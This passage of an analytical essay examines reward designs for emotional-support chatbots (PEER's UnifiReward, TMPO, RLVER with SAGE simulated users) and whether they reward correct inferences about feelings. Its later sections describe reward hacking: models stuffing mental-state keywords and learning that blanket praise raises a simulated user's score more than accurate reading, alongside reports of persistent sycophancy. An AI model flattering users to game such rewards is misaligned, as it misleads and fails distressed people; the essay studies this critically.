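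The ratings are less useful for the end of a conversation, when seekers rated how strong their emotion still was but didn't choose an emotion again. A final rating of 4 would be enough to question a step that calls the seeker free of distress, but no rating can confirm that she felt happy or relieved.

The seekers' ratings in ESConv are hardly any use for the middle of a conversation, because seekers report their feelings only at the beginning and end, and the star ratings describe the supporter's messages. This is a serious limitation because Wang and colleagues deliberately sampled from the middle. They weight each round of a dialogue by a bell curve centred halfway through, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the dialogue's length. The last round is two standard deviations from the centre, so a middle round is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. The researchers favour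 the middle because beginnings and endings are full of greetings and goodbyes.

ESConv's ratings also have problems. About a quarter of the conversations concerned something from the seeker's past, so the seeker may not have felt the emotion strongly while chatting. Liu and colleagues used a drop in intensity as one criterion for keeping a conversation, so seekers who felt no better are rarer in the data than they were in the chats. In 130 conversations that met the other criteria, the rating had not improved. The researchers reviewed these conversations, concluded that most of the seekers had thought a high number meant a positive mood, and changed the ratings in 92% of the 130.

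The correction is probably right in most cases, since the scale is easy to misread and the researchers relied partly on the seekers' star ratings and comments. But a seeker who gave a kind stranger five stars and felt just as bad afterwards would look the same as one who misread the scale. Some of the roughly 120 changed ratings may have come from seekers who were grateful but still distressed, like the targets in the earlier example.

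### How many false steps the reward model catches

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model, UnifiReward, by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter language model that can also process images. UnifiReward evaluates an output in four rounds. It labels each of the three steps True or False in turn, then picks the better of two replies. The researchers compared its answers with the annotators' labels on the 574 test dialogues.

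For each step, they report recall on the False labels (the share of false steps the grader catches) and weighted F1 (the average of the F1 scores for True and False, weighted by how common each label is).

| Grader | Emotion step, weighted F1 | False history steps caught | False emotion steps caught | False strategy steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 6.5% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL before training | 72.1 | 19.3% | 19.0% | 23.2% |
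| Separate PRM | 75.6 | 54.7% | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiReward, original dialogues | 78.6 | 55.5% | 21.5% | 25.2% |
| UnifiReward, with rewritten dialogues | 81.2 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 42.9% |

The best version has a weighted F1 of 81.2 on the emotion step but detects only 30.0% of the false emotion steps. Most of the labels are True, so a grader can get a high weighted F1 without examining the steps.

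Consider a grader that always answers True. Let *p* be the share of steps whose label is True. The grader's precision for True is *p*, because that share of its answers is right, and its recall is 1, because it never misses a True step. Its F1 for True is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 for False is 0, since it never catches one. Weighting the two by *p* and 1 − *p* gives

$$F_{\text{always True}} = p\times\frac{2p}{1+p}+(1-p)\times 0 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

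GPT-4o comes close to approving everything. It caught about 4% of the false emotion steps and scored 75.5. Setting the formula equal to 0.755 gives a *p* of about 0.83. By this estimate, training a reward model on human labels gains about six points over a grader that approves everything.

GPT-4o had also written the steps it was grading, which may be one reason it approved nearly all of them. This is not the whole explanation, because two other untrained models, InternVL3.5 and MiMo-VL, caught only 8% and 9%.

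With *p* at about 0.83, roughly 100 of the 574 emotion steps have the label False. This makes it possible to reconstruct UnifiReward's answers from its two scores:

| | Annotators: True | Annotators: False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiReward: True | 447 | 70 | 517 |
| UnifiReward: False | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 474 | 100 | 574 |

The published scores are averages over several runs, so each count could be off by a few. Still, the annotators had rejected only about half of the steps that UnifiReward flags. It agrees with the annotators on 477 steps, and a grader that always answered True would agree on 474. Kappa between UnifiReward and the labels is about 0.29, far below the 0.69 between annotators.

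UnifiReward is much better at the history step, where it catches two thirds of the errors, probably in part because it had more errors to learn from. The same calculation, applied to the most lenient grader's scores, suggests that about 40% of history steps are labeled False. But only about 20% of strategy steps are labeled False, slightly more than for the emotion step, and UnifiReward still catches 42.9% of the strategy errors. Rarity alone therefore does not explain why errors about feelings are the hardest to find.

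The effect of training supports the same conclusion. Before training on any labels, Qwen3-VL caught 19% of the errors in the history step and 19% in the emotion step. Training on the original dialogues raised the figure to 55.5% for history but only to 21.5% for emotion. The emotion score still rose from 72.1 to 78.6, mainly because the model rejected fewer steps that annotators had accepted, about 30 instead of about 80 by the same reconstruction.

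One would expect this if many rejections depend on things the text doesn't settle. A history step that names the wrong problem contradicts the transcript, and the model can learn to detect contradictions. But if one annotator rejects "sad" for a seeker who says thank you, and another accepts it for a similar seeker, the model has no consistent pattern to learn. SER can't confirm this explanation, because a poor training method could produce the same result.

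The photos helped a little. UnifiReward caught 21.5% of the false emotion steps when trained with them and 18.9% when trained without them.

### Rewriting the seeker

The largest improvement on the emotion step came from rewriting the training dialogues. When Wang and colleagues first had a language model rephrase them, recall for false emotion steps fell to 13.0%. They suspect that the rewritten speakers all sounded like the language model. The researchers then had GPT-4o describe each speaker's personality on four scales, including dominance and steadiness, grouped similar descriptions, and rewrote each dialogue to fit another personality from the same group. With these rewrites, recall rose to 30.0%.

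GPT-4o is instructed to keep the meaning and emotional state of every sentence it rewrites, so that the original labels still apply. This is reasonable if the labels describe what the text conveys, but more doubtful if they are meant to describe the person. One of the scales describes people at its low end as reserved and unlikely to show their emotions. The laboratory studies found that observers read expressive people more accurately than reserved ones, so even a small change in how openly a seeker writes can change what a reader can justifiably infer. Choosing a personality from the same group limits the change but doesn't rule it out.

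Self-reports also no longer apply once a conversation is rewritten. If an ESConv seeker rated her sadness at 2 after the chat, that rating is evidence about her and what she wrote, not about a more talkative version of her that GPT-4o produced later.

### What half a point can teach

UnifiReward's answers are used as rewards to train PEER. PEER gets half a point for each step that UnifiReward labels True, half a point for a reply at least as good as the reference, and one point for an output that contains all its parts. The maximum reward is 3 points, and the emotion step accounts for a sixth of that.

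The reward converts each answer to half a point or nothing, which discards the model's uncertainty. A step gets the same reward whether UnifiReward rates True as slightly more likely than False or as nearly certain.

Wang and colleagues set GRPO to compare four outputs at a time. As with mathematics problems on which every attempt fails, a group whose four emotion steps all get the same answer provides no signal about that step. In the reconstructed table, UnifiReward calls 517 of 574 emotion steps True, or 90%. If each step in a group of four has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of identical answers is

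$$0.9^4+0.1^4 = 0.6561+0.0001 \approx 0.66$$

So in about two thirds of groups, PEER learns nothing about emotions from the emotion step. The true share is probably higher, because the four outputs respond to the same conversation and an easy conversation will tend to yield four passes. The share should also grow during training, as PEER learns to write steps that pass. At a pass rate of 97%, it would be 89%.

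Most of the remaining groups contain one rejected step and three accepted ones. If the four outputs earn the same for everything else, the rejected one is half a point behind. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, its score is −1.73, against +0.58 for each of the others. Half a point is small next to a maximum of 3, but it can determine the whole update when the other rewards are tied. UnifiReward has rejected a step that annotators would have accepted in about half of these cases, if it is as accurate here as on the test set.

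UnifiReward may well be less accurate on the steps PEER writes, because it learned from steps that GPT-4o wrote. PEER's steps also change during training, while UnifiReward stays the same.

The emotion step can also influence the reward for the reply. UnifiReward chooses between two replies after reading all three steps, and under its instructions the reply's strategy should conform to the analysis. Wang and colleagues designed it this way because separate reward models sometimes gave contradictory rewards, for example by favoring an analysis that called for comfort and then a reply that offered practical advice. In a check of 1,000 samples judged by GPT-4o, UnifiReward produced fewer of these contradictions than a separate PRM and outcome reward model.

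Rewarding consistency between the analysis and the reply helps when the analysis is right. But if PEER misreads the lonely woman's thanks as happiness and UnifiReward accepts that reading, a cheerful goodbye fits the analysis, while a gentle question about her evening does not. PEER can then earn half a point for the mistaken step and another half point for the reply based on it.

### What improved, and what could have caused it

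Wang and colleagues compared three versions of PEER and report large gains. They trained the first only to imitate examples (supervised fine-tuning) and trained the second further with GRPO and UnifiReward. For the third, they also reduced the reward for outputs that resembled each other or repeated the conversation, because the model had become repetitive.

They tested these versions in two kinds of simulated conversation, SAGE and ESC-Eval. In both, a language model plays the seeker. SAGE uses the seeker's emotion score after the last turn as the result. In ESC-Eval, two other language models grade the conversation on six qualities, including empathy.

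| Model | SAGE score | ESC-Eval, average | ESC-Eval, empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary prompt | 72.5 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, three-step prompt | 68.4 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| PEER, supervised fine-tuning only | 26.0 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| PEER with UnifiReward | 73.5 | 86.6 | 91.0 |
| PEER with UnifiReward and less repetition | 85.1 | 88.9 | 92.7 |

The large rise from 26.0 to 73.5 shows that reinforcement learning with UnifiReward does something that imitation did not, but it only brought the model back to about where it began. PEER started as Qwen3-VL, which scored 72.5 with an ordinary prompt and no training, and supervised fine-tuning had lowered that score by more than 40 points. The clear improvement over the untrained model, from 72.5 to 85.1, came only when training also discouraged repetition. That adjustment is based on the similarity between texts and doesn't assess whether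 an inference about feelings is correct.

The ESC-Eval results are similar. The quality closest to reading emotions well is empathy, where the top grade requires that the model "accurately identifies emotional type and intensity". The final version of PEER scored 92.7 on empathy and the untrained model scored 91.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. PEER improved more in sounding human, where its score rose from 67.0 to 87.2, and in the quality of its suggestions. Its safety score fell from 98.8 to 91.6.

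Human annotators also compared PEER's replies with those of GPT-4o, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on 200 conversations with images. All four models used the three-step prompt so that annotators would not recognize them by their style. Wang and colleagues describe PEER's performance as competitive. Human judgments are better evidence about the replies than a language model's grades, but these annotators, like those who labelled the steps, were reading someone else's conversation.

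A separate safety test included 104 messages in which someone disclosed a crisis. Untrained Qwen3-VL suggested contacting a professional, a hotline or someone the person trusted in 9.6% of its replies. This rose to 40.4% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 30.8% in the final version, after UnifiReward was introduced. Training evidently helped overall, but the final model still left out such advice in more than two thirds of its replies.

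None of these comparisons isolates the emotion step. The version with UnifiReward differs from the supervised one in five rewards: three for the steps, one for the reply and one for completeness. The reward for the reply could account for much of the gain, since PEER's reasoning affects both simulations only through its replies. The reward for the history step could also contribute, because UnifiReward judges that step much more accurately.

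One more training run would help to separate these causes. It would give every emotion step its half point, regardless of UnifiReward's output, and keep the other rewards unchanged. If PEER did just as well, the labels on emotion steps would have made no difference that these tests can measure. By the calculation above, the published training already resembles such a run in about two thirds of its groups.

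Even a clear loss in that run would show only that the labels help produce replies that a simulated seeker or an annotator likes. Testing whether PEER infers feelings more accurately after training would require comparing its emotion steps with what people said they felt, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. ESConv would allow a modest one without new data. Someone could give PEER and untrained Qwen3-VL the opening messages of ESConv chats not used in training, then count how often each model names the emotion the seeker had chosen beforehand.

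## Rewards that do without a human correctness label

PEER's reward model relies on people to judge whether statements about a seeker's feelings are correct. Developers who avoid that judgment may reward features of the reasoning that a program or another language model can check, such as its wording or whether it contradicts itself. Or they may leave the reasoning ungraded and reward the reply's effect on a simulated user, a language model that plays a person.

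### Counting words about the mind

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to reason about emotions in video, sound and text. Their method, TMPO, draws on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel. They describe the mental states in the model's reasoning as a source of process supervision, which suggests that something checks whether each stated belief or feeling is right. But none of the four rewards they add together does this directly:

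$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{structure}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{process}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The structure reward is the share of required step headings that appear in the right order. The content reward compares the final answer with the label in the dataset. For the consistency reward, a judging model looks for contradictions within the reasoning, or between the reasoning and the material it describes. The reward is 1 if the judge finds none and 0.1 otherwise. The process reward counts words:

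$$R_{\text{process}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{|S \cap V|}{\eta}\right)$$

Here *S* is the set of distinct words in the reasoning, so repeating a word doesn't increase the reward. *V* is a list of words about mental states, such as "belief", "intention" and "desire", and *η* is how many of them the reasoning needs to earn the full reward.

Suppose *η* is 3 and the model writes about the woman who is alone for the holidays: "Her intention is to try the games, her desire is for company and her belief is that they will help, so she is happy." This earns the full process reward, and would still earn it if the last word were "lonely". The sentence "She thanks me, but earlier she couldn't stop thinking about how alone she was" earns nothing, although it makes better use of the chat.

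Luo and colleagues want the model to fill its reasoning template with language that reflects genuine thinking about minds. They call the word-count reward a "gentle stylistic nudge" and keep it to 4% of the maximum reward so that the model won't stuff its reasoning with keywords.

They tested the rewards on HitEmotion, a benchmark of 24 tasks they assembled from existing datasets. Level 1 covers recognizing emotions, level 2 understanding them in context, and level 3 explaining their causes. The table shows the average scores as they added the rewards one at a time.

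| Rewards used in training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step order | 56.6 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| Step order, final answer | 62.6 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Step order, final answer, contradictions | 65.1 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| All four, including the word count | 65.8 | 64.7 | 63.6 |

The answer reward adds six or seven points, and the check for contradictions adds about three. The word count adds 0.7 points, which could partly be chance, since there is only one figure for each combination.

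The word-count reward lowers the average score if its weight is too large. The average over the three levels is 64.0 without the reward, 64.7 at a weight of 0.1, and 62.3 at a weight of 0.5. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model putting keywords ahead of logic. They could detect the drop only because the tasks have answer labels, which a support chat lacks.

### Correct answers about actors and sitcom characters

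Luo and colleagues write that well-defined answers are readily available in mathematics and coding, whereas in social reasoning "objective answers are not easily obtainable". Yet their largest gain comes from rewarding correct answers, which they took from existing datasets where "correct" has several meanings.

Two of the tasks use recordings of 24 professional actors who speak or sing with a given emotion. The correct answer is the emotion performed, so "sad" is correct for a sad performance even if the actor was enjoying herself.

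Other tasks use scenes from television, including the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. A character can't report what he felt, so the label records how annotators interpreted the scene. One could argue that the scriptwriter's intention is a better standard, but the character has no private feeling that both the annotators and the scriptwriter could have missed. Annotators who read a real person's chat can all be wrong about what that person felt.

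Some of the datasets do contain real people. In one set of online opinion videos, five crowdworkers rated the sentiment of each clip, so the standard is again what observers think. Another task is to identify which emotion a film clip arouses in its audience, using clips that researchers had tested on 364 viewers. This is closer to people's own experience, but it concerns the typical viewer rather than any particular one. One level 2 task has little to do with feelings, since it involves identifying unstated attributes of products such as clothes and jewellery.

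The model improved on the HitEmotion tasks, but this is weak evidence that it would recognize what a support chatbot's user feels, because most of the labels describe what a performance or clip conveys to others.

The reasoning that the model first learned to imitate has a similar limitation. Before reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples. GPT-5 wrote three chains of reasoning for each clip, and the researchers kept examples in which at least one chain reached the dataset's label. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected or replaced the failures, and two doctoral students checked the results against the clips. This process favours steps that lead to the expected answer, as sampled continuations do in mathematics. A chain that reaches "sad" by giving a character a belief he never had can stay in the training data unless one of the students notices.

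### Checks by a judging model

The consistency reward is the part of TMPO closest to grading a step, since the judging model compares the reasoning with the evidence. But it only penalizes contradictions. It can catch a model that calls the seeker furious or says she is surrounded by family, but "She is happy" and "She is relieved but lonely" are both compatible with her warm thanks, so both would earn the full reward.

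*MindPower* (2025) also uses a reward to shape reasoning about other minds. Its Mind-Reward encourages agents that see and act in a scene to keep their reasoning consistent with their behaviour. One of its tasks is to correct a false belief. If someone looks for her keys in a drawer after another person has moved them, the agent can tell from the scene that her belief is false. It can't confirm in the same way that a smiling person is lonely, so it could wrongly conclude that she is happy, act accordingly, and still have reasoning that matches its behaviour.

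*EmotionThinker* (2026) applies GRPO to reasoning about emotion in speech and emphasizes prosody, the rhythm and melody of a voice. A reasoning step can refer to a trembling voice or a long pause, which a chat transcript leaves out. This extra evidence should help, though people can control their tone as well as their words.

In *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a model for supportive conversations writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and then a reply. A judging model scores this output without a reference answer, using a rubric of written criteria such as emotional grounding and fit with the user's personality.

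Yuan and colleagues argue that such scores are easier to interpret than a single number from a reward model. A developer can see, for example, that an output lost points for ignoring the user's background. But the judging model is still an observer, and a rubric criterion for emotional accuracy gives it no new information about what the user feels.

There is also no user to ask in this case. Yuan and colleagues collected 671 profiles that real people had written on an online forum, and GPT-4o then played these people in conversations about emotional situations from another dataset, so the people themselves never took part.

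### A model that plays the user

A simulated user can do more than supply the other half of a conversation. In SAGE, one of the two simulations used to test PEER, it also scores the chatbot. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, describe how a conversation works:

1. A language model invents a person from a few character traits, three sample remarks and an age. It gives the person a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking.
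2. It then writes a background story to fit a hidden intention, such as wanting the other person to listen attentively. The story includes rules for which kinds of reply would raise or lower this person's mood.
3. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator writes out what the reply tries to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the person thinks and feels. It then raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100 by up to ten points.
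4. The simulator writes the person's next message to suit the new score, without revealing the hidden intention.
5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls very low, or after a set number of turns.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. (They belong to the group at the technology company Tencent that built SAGE, not to the team behind PEER.) If *e* is the emotion score after the last turn, *T*, the reward for the conversation is

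$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Suppose a simulator plays the woman who is alone for the holidays. Her hidden intention is to have someone listen, and her score starts at 50. The chatbot suggests strategy games, and the score falls by 4. It then asks what the evenings are like, which raises the score by 8, and acknowledges how long they must seem, which raises it by 7. The final score is 61, and the reward is 0.61.

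Some versions of the model also write private thoughts before each reply, such as "She wants practical ideas". The reward is zero if the thoughts are missing from the marked place, but nothing grades their content. RLVER therefore uses outcome supervision, and an inference about the user's feelings affects the reward only through the replies.

Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They used GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method.

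| Training | Private thoughts | Average final score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version nearly matched the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 79.9. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test barely changed (from 77.8 to 76.6), so the training did little damage elsewhere. Its score on everyday chats, which it had not trained on, rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

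DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the test used new scenarios but the same assumptions about what pleases people. The results show that the trained model became much better at raising DeepSeek-V3's scores. Whether it also became better at supporting people depends on how well those scores represent them.

### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In mathematics, a reward is verifiable if a program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because the simulator follows set reasoning steps to work out each change in score from the user's personality, goals and conversation so far. They describe the scores as deterministic, meaning the same conversation should yield the same score. A developer can also read the simulator's written reasons for each change.

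A reward model like UnifiReward outputs only a verdict, but a developer who wonders why a SAGE conversation scored 61 can look up the turn where the score fell.

But a correct calculation about the baker's rolls is true of something outside the program, whereas rerunning the simulator only confirms that it gives the same score. The procedure makes the score reliable, but the score may still not be valid.

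The simulated woman has no mood apart from what the simulator writes, so its score can't be wrong about her. If it puts her at 61, she has no hidden loneliness that the score fails to reflect. The score can still be wrong about the real people she stands in for.

### How people have checked the scores

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between SAGE's emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how much a client feels understood and respected by a counsellor. The emotion scores also have a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversations were. Wang and colleagues cite such results as evidence that the simulation is psychologically realistic.

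However, DeepSeek-V3, not a client, filled in the questionnaire after reading the simulated users' inner thoughts. As the default simulator, it had also written those thoughts. Because the same model also produced the other ratings of the same conversations, a high correlation is unsurprising.

In a smaller check, four human annotators received the same information as the simulator for 100 moments in conversations and said whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time on average, and with the majority 90.0%. The annotators agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time.

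People therefore find the simulator's reactions plausible. These reactions also agree with the typical observer's judgement more closely than annotators agree with each other, much as GPT-4's readings of emotional events matched the average reader's. But the annotators were imagining how someone else would react, and nobody compared the simulator's reactions with those of a person who had received the reply.

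The check also ignored the size of each change. A rise of one point and a rise of ten count as the same answer, though they affect the reward very differently. Errors can also accumulate over a conversation. If the simulator has a 90% chance of matching the majority at each turn, independently of the others, it will match on all eight turns only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the final score, but a consistent tendency to raise the score too much in response to praise would add up.

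Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with other simulators made little difference to which chatbots did best. Four simulators' rankings of ten chatbots had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. These correlations again measure agreement between observers, and the simulators may make the same errors about people.

Comparisons with real people suggest some of those mistakes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), a simulated client had relatable concerns but lacked the ambiguity and resistance of real distress. These gaps are serious for emotion inference because seekers are hardest to read when they give ambiguous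 answers or hide what they feel.

### Whether a wrong inference lowers the reward

There is a good case for leaving the inference ungraded. Unlike PEER's annotators, SAGE's simulator has information that the chatbot lacks, namely the hidden intention that the chatbot has to infer. If the chatbot decides that the woman wants practical ideas when she wants someone to listen, its advice should lower her score, even if every outside reader would have made the same mistake.

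RLVER's results with private thoughts support this argument to some extent. With PPO, the version that wrote them scored 17.5 points higher than the version that didn't, though nobody had labelled any thought as right or wrong. Outcome rewards also improved the ungraded step labels in TIPS, but Fan and colleagues could check those labels against human ones. RLVER's higher emotion score doesn't show that its thoughts about users became more accurate.

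Another problem with the argument is that a wrong inference doesn't always lead to a worse reaction. Suppose the chatbot takes the woman's thanks as a sign that she is proud of coping alone, and tells her that she is strong and must be a good friend. She isn't proud, and she had hoped it would ask about her evenings, but the compliment cheers her up and her score rises. Training then reinforces the mistaken thought along with the praise, just as it reinforced "there are 2 days in a day" in the problem about face masks.

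Praise can even be the better strategy for a chatbot that could infer her feelings fairly well. Suppose that it raises the score by 6 whatever the user feels. A reply based on a specific reading raises the score by 7 if the reading is right and lowers it by 3 if it is wrong. If the reading is right with probability *p*, the expected change is

$$7p - 3(1-p) = 10p - 3$$

This exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 0.9. In the earlier example of 46 seekers who wrote the same message, the best reading, "happy", had a probability of 0.52. Acting on it would raise the score by 2.2 on average, so the chatbot would score higher by praising everyone. If praise had no effect on the score, acting on a reading would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 0.3.

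RLVER's standard simulator partly shares this weakness. Wang and colleagues say it may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply doesn't address the user's goal. During training, praise and expressions of empathy became much more frequent, while advice and analysis remained rare. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards genuine empathy, and they show that the model wasn't just writing longer replies. But a model learning to please everyone could change in the same way.

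The users' hidden intentions provide some protection against flattery. In 57 of the 500 training scenarios the user wants praise for what they did, and in 66 the user wants to hear that they were not at fault. In another 132, the user wants critical analysis or help reflecting on their own part in what happened, and flattery should fail. The chatbot therefore has some reason to find out what each user wants.

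But the model mostly has to find out what the user wants from the conversation, which is different from what the user feels. Someone who wants to hear that she did nothing wrong may feel guilty, angry or afraid of losing a friend, and "It wasn't your fault" could raise her score in each case.

Wang and colleagues found that models did worse when trained with a stricter simulator, which reveals less about its feelings and requires the chatbot to address its actual goal. The stricter simulator reacted positively to 33% of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52% for the standard one. With private thoughts, models trained with the stricter simulator scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for models trained with the standard simulator. Without private thoughts, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. The models trained with the standard simulator also did better on a test that used the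 stricter one.

The researchers suspect that a reserved simulated user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from, much like a mathematics problem on which every attempt fails. A model learns something quickly from a simulator that is easy to please, but it isn't penalized for misreading the user. A more realistic simulator penalizes misreadings, but a small model may learn very little from it.

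S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the training improves inference in *Can You Break RLVER?*. They ran 480 conversations in which simulated users manipulate the chatbot, escalate the conflict or demand unconditional agreement. The version trained with PPO and private thoughts averaged a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, and its detection of hidden intentions was 47% higher. But the two did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state.

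We would expect this if the reward teaches a model what users want to hear more than what they feel. S K and colleagues are careful about the result, which concerns observable behaviour with one family of simulators. The model might track the user's feelings without showing it in a way the measure detects.

Training with an empathy reward can fail to correct a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when the training uses no simulated user. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which GRPO with an empathy reward raised the same Qwen model's score on a counselling test from 3.59 to 3.92 but did not correct its sycophancy.

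SAGE would also let developers grade the inference. The simulator writes down the user's thoughts and feelings at every turn, so a judging model could compare them with the chatbot's private thoughts and label each inference True or False. The complimentary reply would lose points for calling the woman proud. Unlike PEER's labels, these would have a definite right answer. But they would teach the chatbot how DeepSeek-V3 imagines people feel, and it could become very good at that while still misreading real people who are grateful and distressed.

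### The rewards and the four criteria

The table compares these rewards with the four criteria for a correct statement about feelings (self-report, consensus, evidential support and usefulness).

| Reward | What earns it | Nearest criterion | Reward for reading a lonely seeker as happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMPO's word count | Words such as "belief" and "intention" | None | The same as for any other reading in similar words |
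| TMPO's check for contradictions | Reasoning in which a judging model finds no contradiction | Evidential support, in a weak form | Full, unless something in the chat rules happiness out |
| TMPO's answer reward | A match with the dataset's label | Usually consensus | Full, if annotators chose "happy" |
| Rubric scores of Yuan and colleagues | Approval by a judging model | Evidential support, as one observer sees it | Probably high |
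| RLVER's emotion score | A better mood in the simulated user | Usefulness | High, if the reply still pleases her |

RLVER's score resembles a self-report, since it comes from the other party to the conversation. It avoids some problems with real self-reports because the simulator produces it immediately after each reply, without social pressure to be polite. But SAGE defines the score as a mixture of the user's mood and engagement in the conversation. A score of 61 could reflect either relief or mild amusement, so even a perfect simulator's score would not show whether an inference such as "relieved but still anxious" was correct.

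Wang and colleagues compare the final score to a real user's satisfaction rating. Developers could replace the simulator with such ratings, so that the reward came from people who have feelings. Uesato and colleagues' concern about manipulation would still apply.
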